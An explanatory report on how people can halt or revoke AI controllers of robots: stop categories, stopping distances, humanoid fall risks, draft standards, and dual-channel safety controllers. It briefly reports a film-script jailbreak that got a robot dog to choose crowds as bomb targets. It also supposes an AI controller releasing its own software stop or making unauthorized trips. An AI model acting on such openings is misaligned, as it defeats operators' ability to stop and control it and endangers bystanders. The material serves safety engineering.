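# Independent safety controllers, safety gates and revocable authorization for AI-operated robots

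## How an AI operates a robot, and where it can be prevented

In an AI-operated robot, a trained model chooses the movements during the task, usually from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Older industrial robots repeat a fixed program. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez (2026) describes in *AI robots can go rogue* how engineers made a safety practice of mapping the arm's path and putting a cage or a laser tripwire around it. A robot that plans on the spot, in a hospital ward or a kitchen, has no path to map in advance. Builders and operators therefore want other ways to prevent the AI from operating the robot when something goes wrong. A separate device can cut power to the motors, a check between the model and the motors can refuse commands, and an operator can withdraw the model's permission to command the robot. The simplest measure is to halt the robot causing trouble,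 but this leaves the AI running and able to use other robots.

Most of these models are vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take in pictures, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction, and output movements. The AI controller is such a model and the software around it, which together decide what a robot does. A body is one physical robot that an AI controller can operate.

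### From an instruction to a turning wheel

Suppose a wheeled robot carries supplies through a hospital at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A single AI controller on a server drives it and nineteen others. A nurse asks for a box of dressings in room 12.

The sentence first has to be turned into a series of steps, and in many systems a separate reasoning model does this. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this model the orchestrator and gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes to take, and sends an instruction, such as to pack the rain jacket, to a second model, the action model. The action model splits that instruction into segments of a few seconds each and then into movements of the arm and gripper. For the hospital robot, the steps might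 be to leave the store room, follow the corridor and stop at the door of room 12.

An action model usually outputs a short run of movements at once, called a chunk. For a wheeled robot, a chunk might be the next 50 targets for speed and steering. The steps after this don't need AI. The motion controller, a conventional program on the robot, takes the targets one by one, compares each with the measured speed of the wheels and works out how hard the motors must push. The motor drives, the power electronics between the battery and the motors, turn that into electric current. The motors turn the wheels, and the brakes slow or hold them.

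These layers act at very different rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes four: how often the sensors deliver measurements, how often the model makes a new prediction from a fresh observation, how often targets reach the motion controller, and how often the motion controller adjusts the motors. In one example, a small neural network trained to make a humanoid stand up after a fall sets new joint targets 50 times a second, while the joints correct themselves 500 times a second. Large models are slower. In tests by the X Square Robot team, reported in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), each robot sent its server a new request at most once every 180 milliseconds, or five to six times a second.

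With these rates the hospital robot would cover the following distances between one update and the next.

| Layer | Where it runs | How often it acts | Distance covered at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, which plans the steps | Often a server | Every few seconds, or less often | Several metres |
| Action model, which produces chunks | Server or robot | Up to 5.6 times a second | 27 cm |
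| Targets reaching the motion controller | Robot | 50 times a second | 3 cm |
| Motor correction | Robot | 500 times a second | 3 mm |

A robot can receive targets in quick succession even when its model is slow. *Physical AI* calculates that at 50 targets a second, a chunk of 50 lasts one second and a request that takes 100 milliseconds spans five targets. All 50 commands the motors receive in that second may be based on a single camera image of the corridor. The monograph measures this delay as observation age, the time between the sensor reading behind a command and the moment the command takes effect. If the hospital robot played its chunk to the end, the last target would take effect about 1.08 seconds after the camera image (0.1 seconds for the request and 49 intervals of 0.02 seconds), and the robot would have rolled 1.6 metres in that time. The plan would not account for anyone who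 stepped out of a doorway after the image was taken. Well-designed systems replace a chunk long before it runs out, but some commands are always queued on the robot, and they keep it moving for a while after the model has stopped sending.

### Where the model runs

The motion controller, drives and brakes are always on the robot. The model can run on the robot, on a server in the same building or in a distant data centre, or be split between these locations.

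Large models run slowly on a robot's own computer. On the Jetson Orin, a common onboard computer made by Nvidia, the VLA model π0.5 takes about 1.4 seconds to make one prediction, according to *EagleVLA* (2026). The hospital robot would cover 2.1 metres in that time. More powerful computers weigh more and use more battery power, so operators often move the model to a server.

That adds its own delays. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes trials in which a real robot arm carried out 25 actions at 20 per second, then waited for the next chunk. Depending on the set-up that ran the model, the wait ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, and the arm's effective rate fell from 17.7 actions a second to 5. The cloud's reply is also slightly out of date when it arrives. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that the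 reply describes the scene as the camera saw it when the request was sent, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts.

An arm waiting for its next chunk of actions can usually hold still. A robot on wheels is harder to handle, because a robot given a target speed keeps moving until it gets a new command, while one given a target position stops when it gets there. *Physical AI* warns that repeating the last action indefinitely can be especially dangerous when that action is a velocity or a torque. Robots therefore need a fallback, a prepared behaviour for when normal commands stop arriving or a check rejects them. For example, X Square Robot's controller pauses the robot when its action queue is empty.

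Google DeepMind runs its robot models both on cloud servers and on the robots themselves. Its head of robotics, Carolina Parada, announced its newest VLA model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). That model runs on cloud servers, which causes some delay, as UA.News reports in *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Humanoids that use it have assembled car components in several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe, with a success rate of 96 percent. For places without a reliable network, the company has a smaller model that runs on the robot, part of the family that Parada presented in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). Shutting down a server doesn't stop a model that runs on the robot, and an order sent over the network can't reach a robot that has lost its connection.

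### One controller, many bodies

In current systems, the AI model is separate from the robot it controls, and one model can run several kinds of robot. The model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* controlled three different machines with the same checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) and no extra training for any of them: ALOHA, a platform with two small arms; a pair of Franka industrial arms; and the humanoid Apollo. ALOHA could do tasks for which the team had collected training data only on the Franka arms, and the Franka arms could do tasks from ALOHA's data. One checkpoint of the next generation, Gemini Robotics 2, ran both a whole walking humanoid and a two-armed workstation, according to Infobae's *Google presenta una IA para que robots humanoides aprendan a dominar todo* (2026), and the onboard version adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer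 than 200 examples.

A fleet of similar robots can also share a processor. X Square Robot's team, which has hundreds of robots at work, built a system that lets many of them use one graphics processor, the chip that runs the model. In tests with emulated robots, which are programs that send requests as a real robot would, one processor served 15, 18 or 24 robots depending on the model. The team required at least half of the replies to arrive within 150 milliseconds and no request to fail. Adamopoulos (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, reports that a local server with four processors and eight different models served up to 64 robots, with 98 percent of replies on time. Twenty hospital robots are an ordinary load for one server by these standards.

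When a technician switches off one of twenty robots run by the same AI controller, the controller can still operate the other nineteen. Switching off one robot is enough if the problem was a jammed wheel, but a fault in the model, or an instruction that someone slipped into it, also affects the commands to the others. A robot can also receive a new model overnight, and a year of safe operation under the old model is then weak evidence of how the robot will behave. *Physical AI* defines the wider term *embodiment* to include a robot's tools and sensors, so replacing an arm's two-fingered gripper with a hand creates a different embodiment.

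### Four places to prevent operation

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some models can stop the robot themselves. The reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can detect a person who comes too close and call for a safe stop. These safeguards work only if the model assesses the situation correctly. Google DeepMind has published 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot do something dangerous, and UA.News reports that the company's newest system has a safety rate of 98.8 percent against such attempts. At that rate, about 18 of the 1,500 would still succeed. Barez argues for layers of protection that do not depend on the AI being right. These can be placed at four points between the model and the motors.

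The lowest level at which an AI can be prevented from operating a robot is motor power. An independent safety controller is a device separate from the AI controller that can stop the robot without the AI controller's cooperation, for example when someone presses a red button or a laser scanner detects a person in the way. In the design in *Physical AI*, this device has its own path to the motors, separate from the one that carries commands. *Physical AI* states that a software request to cancel the robot's task is not an emergency stop, because the request passes through programs that may have crashed, and the machinery may need time to slow down even after they accept it. Each stop acts on a single robot, and some categories of stop cut the power at once while others cut it only after the robot has braked.

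The next place up to intervene is at individual commands, where a safety gate between the AI controller and the motors passes, changes or refuses each one. It could limit the hospital robot to walking pace in an empty corridor and to a crawl beside a bed, while keeping it useful in both. The gate has to be quick. When X Square Robot's team deliberately delayed each delivery of actions by 200 milliseconds, their robots completed 29.6 percent fewer parcels, and a gate that added the same delay might reduce output by about as much. Its refusals also have to last, because if a restart or a new version of the model erases one, the AI controller can send the command again. Persistent gating prevents this by applying to every command and keeping each refusal in force until an authorized person resets it.

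An authorization is a checkable grant, such as a signed mission file, that states which controller may do what, with which body, where and for how long. Revocation is the withdrawal of that grant before its planned end. The check should run on the robot, because a controller that has lost its permission may keep sending commands. In *Physical AI*, a local program called the executor accepts commands only under a lease, an authorization that lapses unless a supervisor renews it. New output from the model cannot renew the lease, so an AI controller cannot stay in charge just by continuing to send commands. Revocation can cover one of the twenty robots or all of them, and it leaves the machines intact for a human driver or another controller.

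Finally, the operator can shut down the model itself on the server, which stops its commands to all twenty robots at once.

Intervening closer to the model in this chain affects more robots, but the result is less certain. Cutting a robot's motor power needs only a few simple parts to work, and it affects only that robot. Shutting down the model affects every robot that the server drives, but what each robot then does depends on the commands still in its queue and on its fallback.

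### Safe is not the same as authorized

A robot can move safely on a trip it isn't authorized to make. Suppose the hospital robot delivers its dressings and then drives on to a records room that nobody approved. It keeps to its speed limit and gives way to a patient on crutches. The independent safety controller does not intervene because the scanner has found no one in the way, and a gate that checks speed and distance correctly passes every command. A robot can also be authorized but unsafe, for example if it has full approval for room 12 and runs into a trolley on the way there.

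Safety concerns whether a movement could cause harm, while authorization concerns who allowed it. One device can handle both, because a safety gate that blocks the robot from going through certain doors enforces an authorization by limiting motion. No sensor can supply the list of doors, so someone with the authority to decide has to write it, and the robot needs a way to verify that the AI controller or an intruder hasn't replaced it.

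A series of harmless movements can also serve a harmful purpose. Barez and colleagues got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places for a bomb, using only text prompts framed as dialogue for a film script. A collision sensor does not react to a dog that only walks about and looks at people. Barez's other example, pouring from a kettle, shows that approving an action does not guarantee its safety either. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A permission to make tea and a limit on how fast the arm may tilt would each allow the movement in both cases.

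## Halting a single robot body

A nurse who sees a hospital robot rolling towards a patient on crutches can press the red button on its side. The robot keeps rolling while the signal travels to the switch that controls motor power and the brakes or motors then slow it down. Once it stops, its motors may be without power, or still powered and ready to move it again.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot-arm maker Universal Robots summarizes in *Stop Categories*, a page of its manual. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the robot comes to rest under control and then loses power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors keep their power once the robot is still.

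Schneider Electric, which makes industrial switchgear, describes a category 0 stop as uncontrolled. Motors without power can't brake or steer, so how the robot stops depends on its mechanics. Many robots have spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the electric current holding them open fails, but a wheeled robot without such brakes coasts.

Category 1 avoids the coasting because the motors slow the wheels and keep the robot on its path. But the drives have to work properly for another second or so. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor maker wenglor, describes the cut in power as time-delayed. If the delay runs on a fixed timer, the power goes off even when a faulty drive has failed to brake.

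A category 2 stop suits a pause, such as when an arm must hold its position until a part arrives. But because the motors stay powered, a new command or a drive fault can set them moving again. wenglor allows categories 0 and 1 for shutdown when there is danger, and category 2 only for changes of operating mode. Within such limits, according to Schneider Electric, the choice of category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

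### Emergency stops, protective stops and resets

Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a guide to motor drives, describes an emergency stop as the fastest possible shutdown in a dangerous situation, triggered by one person's manual action. A device such as a laser scanner triggers a protective stop when it detects someone in the robot's path. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, lists dedicated inputs for connecting such devices. The controller's safety inputs trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop.

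In the hospital corridor, the scanner might trigger dozens of protective stops in a shift, too many to send a technician each time. The installer can therefore set a protective stop to end by itself when the scanner's field is clear again. An emergency stop latches, which means it stays in force after the nurse lets go of the button, until someone deliberately resets it. Without the latch, the robot could start moving while the nurse was still helping the patient out of the way.

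Resetting a stop should allow a robot to move again without starting the movement itself. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, requires several steps between a stop and the next movement. The sample program in the company's *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* displays a red STOP button, which cuts power to all the motors, and a separate green button that releases the stop. Releasing the stop allows the motors to have power but does not turn them on, according to the company's *E-Stop Service*. A program has to turn them on through a second service and then send movement commands through a third, both listed in the company's *Robot Services*.

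No step in this sequence requires a person, though. Software can send the same message as the green button, so an AI controller whose program holds the stop connection could release its own stop. Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, an operator can also run the robot without the software stop. Spot also has a physical button at the rear of its body, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. The button cuts motor power, but someone has to be close enough to press it.

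### How far a robot travels before it stops

The distance has two parts. Between the trigger and the first braking force, the robot continues at full speed, so it covers its speed multiplied by the reaction time. It then slows down steadily. Braking takes speed ÷ deceleration seconds, and the average speed during that time is half the starting speed. Adding the two parts gives:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

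If the hospital robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and decelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, it rolls 0.15 metres before it begins to brake and 0.75 metres while braking. It stops after 1.1 seconds, having travelled 0.90 metres. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of the speed, reaction time or deceleration.

| Situation | Speed | Reaction time | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
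|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.90 m |
| Half the speed | 0.75 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.26 m |
| Twice the speed | 3.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.30 m |
| Stop signal one second slower | 1.5 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2.40 m |
| Slippery floor | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.75 m/s² | 1.65 m |
| Power off, no brakes, friction only | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.3 m/s² | 3.90 m |

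Speed matters most because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The last row uses an assumed but plausible value for rolling friction. At that value, the robot travels more than four times as far in a category 0 stop without mechanical brakes as in a controlled stop, even though the category 0 stop cuts the power sooner.

The extra second in the fourth row is realistic for a stop sent over a network. Standard Bots' *Safety*, from the manual for a robot arm, lists times of 50 to 600 milliseconds for a wired emergency stop and 1,000 to 1,600 milliseconds for a stop button on a tablet or in a browser, depending on network delay. If a supervisor halts the hospital robot from a browser, it could travel an extra metre and a half before it starts to brake.

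The scanner's detection distance must also allow for people walking towards the robot. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the work of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, points to ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices. The standard's method combines the relative speed of person and machine, the time the machine needs to reach a safe condition and the distance between them. A visitor who walks towards the hospital robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop. The scanner therefore has to detect that visitor at least 2.55 metres away, before any allowance for measurement error.

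Harder braking would shorten the stopping distance, but it could throw a box off the robot or tip the machine over. The US standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/RIA R15.08-1, covers tipping when a payload is too heavy or too far from the base. A loaded robot may therefore need a lower speed limit instead of stronger brakes.

### When cutting the power does harm

For each robot, engineers choose a safe state, the condition that causes the least harm when something goes wrong. For an arm on a fixed base, this usually means braking every joint and switching off the power. Prather and Keller conclude that the same state is not necessarily safe for a humanoid. A walking robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, so locking its joints generally leaves it unstable.

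The humanoids in the study group's survey average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and nearly all have hard shells. If its joints lock, such a robot topples like a pole. The top of a uniform pole of that height, falling from rest, hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63), or about 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h). If the joints go limp, the robot slumps and probably lands more slowly, but it can still trap a small child or a frail patient under it.

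A humanoid therefore needs free space around it even when it is standing still. Prather and Keller give an illustration, not a proposed rule, of a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, which is 1.63 metres for the average humanoid. The zone changes shape with the robot's velocity to cover the places where it might fall. When someone enters the zone, the robot could plant both feet and hold almost still, leaning so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

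That response fits poorly with the stop categories. A humanoid that stands still under its own balance control is in something like a category 2 stop, which wenglor rules out when there is danger. That rule makes sense for a machine that stays put without power. Cutting a humanoid's power would prevent its motors from moving unexpectedly, but would probably make it fall. A humanoid is also harder to bring to a standstill, because in mid-stride it may need to take another step or swing its arms first. That extra movement could hit someone, and most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards.

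Operators of Spot, a smaller robot, face the same choice. The stop level called CUT removes motor power at once, much like category 0. SETTLE_THEN_CUT, which resembles category 1, tries to stop the robot and sit it down before cutting power. Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt cut makes Spot drop and encourages programmers to use the gentler level, or a similar command, where possible. Settling requires working legs and responsive balance software. If either has failed, the immediate cut is the better option despite the drop, provided that nobody is underneath.

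Robot arms raise a different problem because they often hold things. Prather and Keller cite ISO/TR 20218-1, a technical report on grippers and other tools, which advises that a loss of power should not lead to a loss of load or to unexpected motion. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load when it loses power. A spring can hold the gripper closed instead, but it also keeps hold of a trapped hand, and freeing the hand may require a manual release or restored power. The study group expects future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed. Cutting power immediately during such a lift could drop the person or leave them held by a locked arm.

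Sometimes operators can't stop the robot. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid fell on its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote control reportedly failed. Several engineers tried to hold it down and appeared to struggle to switch it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* also reports the remote failure, and says another humanoid at the event ran too fast, couldn't stop or turn, and crashed into a barrier. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes the thrashing to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently.

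The accounts of the thrashing robot are based on social media videos, and none of the accounts identifies the manufacturer or describes the robot's stop devices. If the remote was the only way to stop the robot, a single failure disabled both steering and stopping. Someone would have had to reach between the moving limbs to press a stop button on the body.

Humanoids also fall without a power cut or a lost signal. In October 2026 Unitree's new H2-X, which the company intends for security and emergency rescue, failed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg (Global Times, *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). Kung fu is much harder on a robot than carrying boxes, so this fall gives little idea of how often a working humanoid would fall.

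### Draft standards for robots that can fall

No published international standard yet covers stopping an industrial robot that needs power to stay upright. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balanced machines, ISO 10218 for industrial robots does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 for service robots does not apply in industry. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer concerned standards.

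The missing standard is being developed as ISO 25785-1. The project was approved in May 2025, and the text was still a working draft that June, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, the version that goes to the full committee for comment. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part.

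ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. This scope spared the committee from having to define a humanoid. The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator. It might not have covered the humanoid that thrashed on the floor in Beijing, because spectators were present and the robot was apparently remote-controlled.

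Robots in shops, offices and homes come under ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, requires personal care robots to be designed to minimize instability such as overturning or falling, and refers to wheelchair test methods. ISO's revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, addresses the conditions for physical contact between robots and people and adds information on the reliability of safety functions. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/FDIS 13482*, the final draft entered formal approval on 24 July 2025. It was still at that stage in June 2026. The revision excludes industrial and medical uses, so a humanoid that lifts patients on a ward could fall outside both drafts.

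China's industry ministry published a draft plan in August 2026 for at least 100 key humanoid robot standards by 2028, including standards on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The plan also calls for a unique identifier for each humanoid, which an operator could use to specify which body a permission covers.

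### What a halt leaves unchanged

After the hospital robot stops in the corridor, the AI controller is still running on its server and operating the other nineteen. This arrangement is easy to build even with commercial robots. Boston Dynamics' *Understanding Spot Programming* notes that a single program can connect to several robots and control them all.

Pressing the stop button also leaves the controller's permissions unchanged. If the robot has approval to deliver to room 12 until noon and a technician resets the button at 11:30, the robot can set off again without new approval. Likewise, stopping the robot after an unauthorized trip to the records room doesn't change its list of permitted destinations.

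The delivery remains in the queue after the robot stops. Fleet software that detects a stationary robot may give its job to the next one. If the nurse pressed the button because the robot was carrying the wrong medicine to a patient, a second robot may set out with the same order. To prevent that, someone has to cancel the job or stop the fleet software from assigning it.

Commands can also stay queued on the halted robot. Suppose thirty movement targets were waiting when the power went off and the robot's software kept them. If the robot restarted five minutes later without clearing the queue, it would follow targets based on an old camera image, in a corridor where someone may since have parked a bed. A proper restart empties the queue and makes the model plan again from a new image. But the same model makes the new plan, and it can send the robot towards the patient again as soon as the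 technician releases the button.

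## Safety controllers separate from the AI

A stop protects people from a faulty AI controller only if that controller can neither block nor release it. Spot's software stop doesn't meet this condition when the same program drives the robot and holds the stop connection. An independent safety controller meets it because it has its own wiring from the button and scanner, its own program and its own control over motor torque.

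The safety controller can break too, and a broken one is hard to notice because the robot works normally until someone presses the stop button and the robot doesn't stop. Much of the design therefore goes into finding faults before anyone needs the button.

### From the button to the motors

The red button on the hospital robot has two electrical contacts, each with its own wire to the safety controller. Current flows through both wires until someone presses the button, which interrupts both currents, so a cut wire or a loose plug has the same effect as a press. If pressing the button completed the circuit instead, a cut wire would disable the button without anyone noticing.

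Two processors in the safety controller each read one of two wires and compare their readings. Each path from a contact through a processor to the motors is called a channel. The robot stops as soon as either wire loses its current. If the other wire doesn't also lose its current within a set time, usually a fraction of a second, the controller blocks a restart until someone has found the fault.

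Comparison alone misses some faults. If a trolley crushes the cable and one of its wires touches a live wire, current keeps flowing in that wire even when someone presses the button. The two readings agree until then, so the fault stays hidden. To find it sooner, the controller interrupts the current in one wire at a time, too briefly for the motors to react, and checks that the interruption reaches the other end. A wire touching a live wire fails this self-test. Other self-tests check the processors' memory and the output switches.

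A frozen program can't run self-tests, so the controller also has a watchdog timer. This small circuit counts down, and the program must reset it many times a second. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the circuit switches off the output. The watchdog doesn't detect a program that runs on schedule but gets the wrong answer, which is one reason to compare two channels.

Many motor drives have an input called safe torque off (STO). A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field. STO blocks the switching signals, so the motor can't produce torque, whatever targets the AI controller sends. The motors can have torque only while both channels allow it.

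STO alone doesn't brake the motors, so *Safety-rated Stop Function*, from Doosan Robotics' manual for its robot arms, also lists other responses. The emergency stop can use STO immediately (stop category 0) or, by default, safe stop 1 (SS1, category 1). The protective stop can also use safe stop 2 (SS2, category 2).

### How quickly a controller finds its own faults

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe a two-channel controller they built from two identical low-cost computer boards. Each board runs a small neural network that finds people in camera images, and orders a stop when someone is too close to the robot. The boards have separate power, memory and watchdogs. Each board measures the other's supply voltage and sends it heartbeats, which are regular messages that show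 a program is still running. Over 10,000 runs, the time from camera image to stop signal averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. In 58 milliseconds, the hospital robot would travel 9 centimetres before it began to brake.

The team then deliberately caused four kinds of fault. The last column of the table shows how far the hospital robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, would travel before each kind was detected.

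| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover | Distance covered before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip running the neural network hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s | 3 mm |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s | 6 cm |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s | 8 cm |
| Sensor fails | 2.01 s | 1.2 s | 3 m |

The team set a two-second threshold for reporting a failed sensor so that a brief dropout would not stop the robot. If one board's camera fails, the other board can still order a stop during those two seconds, as long as its own images are good. If steam from a steriliser blinds both boards' cameras, the robot could roll three metres before either board reports a fault.

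A board that loses power takes 40 seconds to restart, and the other board works alone during that time. If the robot keeps moving, one more fault would leave it without protection. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) gives a stricter rule, taken from the editions of the standards in force at the time. Under that rule, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and the robot must stay in a safe state until someone corrects the fault. The robot loses more working time this way, because it also stops whenever a board restarts.

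### Sharing a chip with ordinary software

A robot's computer has one processor for planning movement and another for communication. Texas Instruments, which makes chips for robots, describes three ways to add two safety channels to these processors.

The layout with the most separation puts each channel on its own safety chip. The ordinary processors can then overheat, crash or receive a faulty update without changing the program on either safety chip. The two chips may still share a circuit board, a power supply and a cable to the drives, so a power surge or a spilled drink can affect both.

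In a mixed layout, one safety channel runs inside an ordinary processor and the other on a separate safety chip. The channel inside the processor shares silicon, cooling and often a power supply with the software it may have to override. Chip makers limit the effect of this sharing by giving the channel its own core, memory and clock. If this separation fails, the safety chip can still stop the robot, but it no longer has a reliable second channel to compare against.

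The most compact layout runs one safety channel in the main processor and the other in the communication processor, with no separate safety chip. Texas Instruments' *Dual integrated safety controllers* (2022) lists less board space and lower component cost as advantages. If one chip breaks, the channel in the other still works, so the layout can tolerate a single hardware fault. But both channels depend on barriers inside chips that also run ordinary software, and the communication processor handles traffic from outside the robot. An error in how the manufacturer built the barriers could affect both channels at once.

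If a robot's AI model runs on the main processor, it shares the chip with a safety channel, and an intruder who takes over the model's software has only one barrier left to breach before reaching that channel. If the model runs on a server, the communication processor receives its commands and is more exposed. The robot's safety rating alone doesn't show where each channel runs or who can change its program, but a buyer can ask the manufacturer.

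### What a safety rating measures

Two international standards rate how reliably a safety function works. ISO 13849-1, written for machinery, has five performance levels (PL), from a, the least reliable, to e. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Both measure reliability by the number of dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated PFH or PFHd. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the safety function from working when needed, so a fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count.

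Older editions of ISO 13849-1 called this number a probability, while the revised standard calls it an average frequency. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says the new name makes no technical difference. The limits for each level in the table come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*. The last column shows each limit multiplied by 10,000 robots and the 8,760 hours in a year.

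| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Failures a year among 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 876 to 8,760 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 263 to 876 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 88 to 263 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 9 to 88 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.9 to 9 |

Industrial machinery usually reaches level d and sometimes e, according to Texas Instruments (2022). Engineers can't find such rates by watching one machine, since a failure every million hours means one in 114 years. They calculate the rate from the parts and the layout. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists four inputs:

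- the category, which describes the layout and how well it withstands faults, from B and 1 to 4
- the average time before a channel fails dangerously
- the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect
- a score for protection against failures that affect several parts at once.

Schneider Electric explains that engineers calculate a safety function's rate of dangerous failure by adding the rates of all its parts. Suppose a factory connects a laser scanner with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour to a robot whose protective stop has a rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The combined rate is 2.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 56% higher than the robot's alone but still within performance level d. The robot maker doesn't know which scanner the customer will choose, so whoever installs the system has to recalculate the total.

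These calculations usually assume that a part is as likely to fail in its nineteenth year as in its first. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft ISO report, warns users to check that this holds for their own system. The assumption fits electronics within their rated life better than it fits a button that cleaners soak with disinfectant every night.

### Ten thousand robots for a year

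Doosan Robotics' manual lists a rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the protective stop, which reaches performance level d, category 3 and SIL 2. The emergency stop has a lower rate, 2.87 × 10⁻⁸, and reaches level e, category 4 and SIL 3. On an arm running day and night, the protective stop would fail dangerously about once in 640 years and the emergency stop about once in 4,000 years.

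A large fleet makes such failures routine:

emergency stop: 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 hours × 10,000 robots = 2.5 failures a year

protective stop: 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 hours × 10,000 robots = 15.6 failures a year

Neither number is a count of injuries. A failed emergency stop harms someone only if that person needs it before anyone discovers the fault and the robot then hits them. If staff test every button each morning, a failure stays hidden for half a day on average. If each robot also has one emergency a month, the whole fleet would have about 2.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30 = 0.04 presses a year that did nothing, or one in 24 years. Without the morning test, most of the 2.5 failures would stay hidden until someone pressed the button in an emergency.

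The protective stop has less margin. In a busy corridor the scanner might trigger it dozens of times a shift, so a robot whose protective stop had failed would probably need it within the hour, long before the next morning's test. Most of these failures to stop would still not cause a collision, because people step aside and the AI controller normally slows the robot for them as well. But the protective stop, which works without anyone pressing a button, is about six times as likely to fail as the button-operated stop.

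Doosan Robotics tells users to treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure, not a safeguard. Even an emergency stop that never failed would need someone nearby to notice the danger and reach the button in time, and the stop's failure rate doesn't account for this.

### Failures that affect both channels

Two channels help only if they fail at different times. Suppose each channel has one dangerous failure per million hours and a test finds any failure within 24 hours. If the failures are independent, the second channel will rarely fail before a test finds the first failure. The rate of both failing together is one channel's failure rate squared times the test interval, or (10⁻⁶)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

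Now suppose that 2 percent of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, meaning that the same cause also disables the other channel. That adds 0.02 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, per hour, which is over 800 times the rate at which both channels fail independently. Testing every hour instead of every day would barely change the total, and a third channel would not help if the same cause disabled it too.

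Some common-cause failures are physical. A voltage surge on a shared supply can damage both processors. A loss of power is less serious because the output needs power to permit torque, so the robot stops. If both channels read the same scanner, tape over its window or a box blocking its view affects both. Good scanners detect a dirty window, but comparing the processors' results cannot reveal a person the scanner missed.

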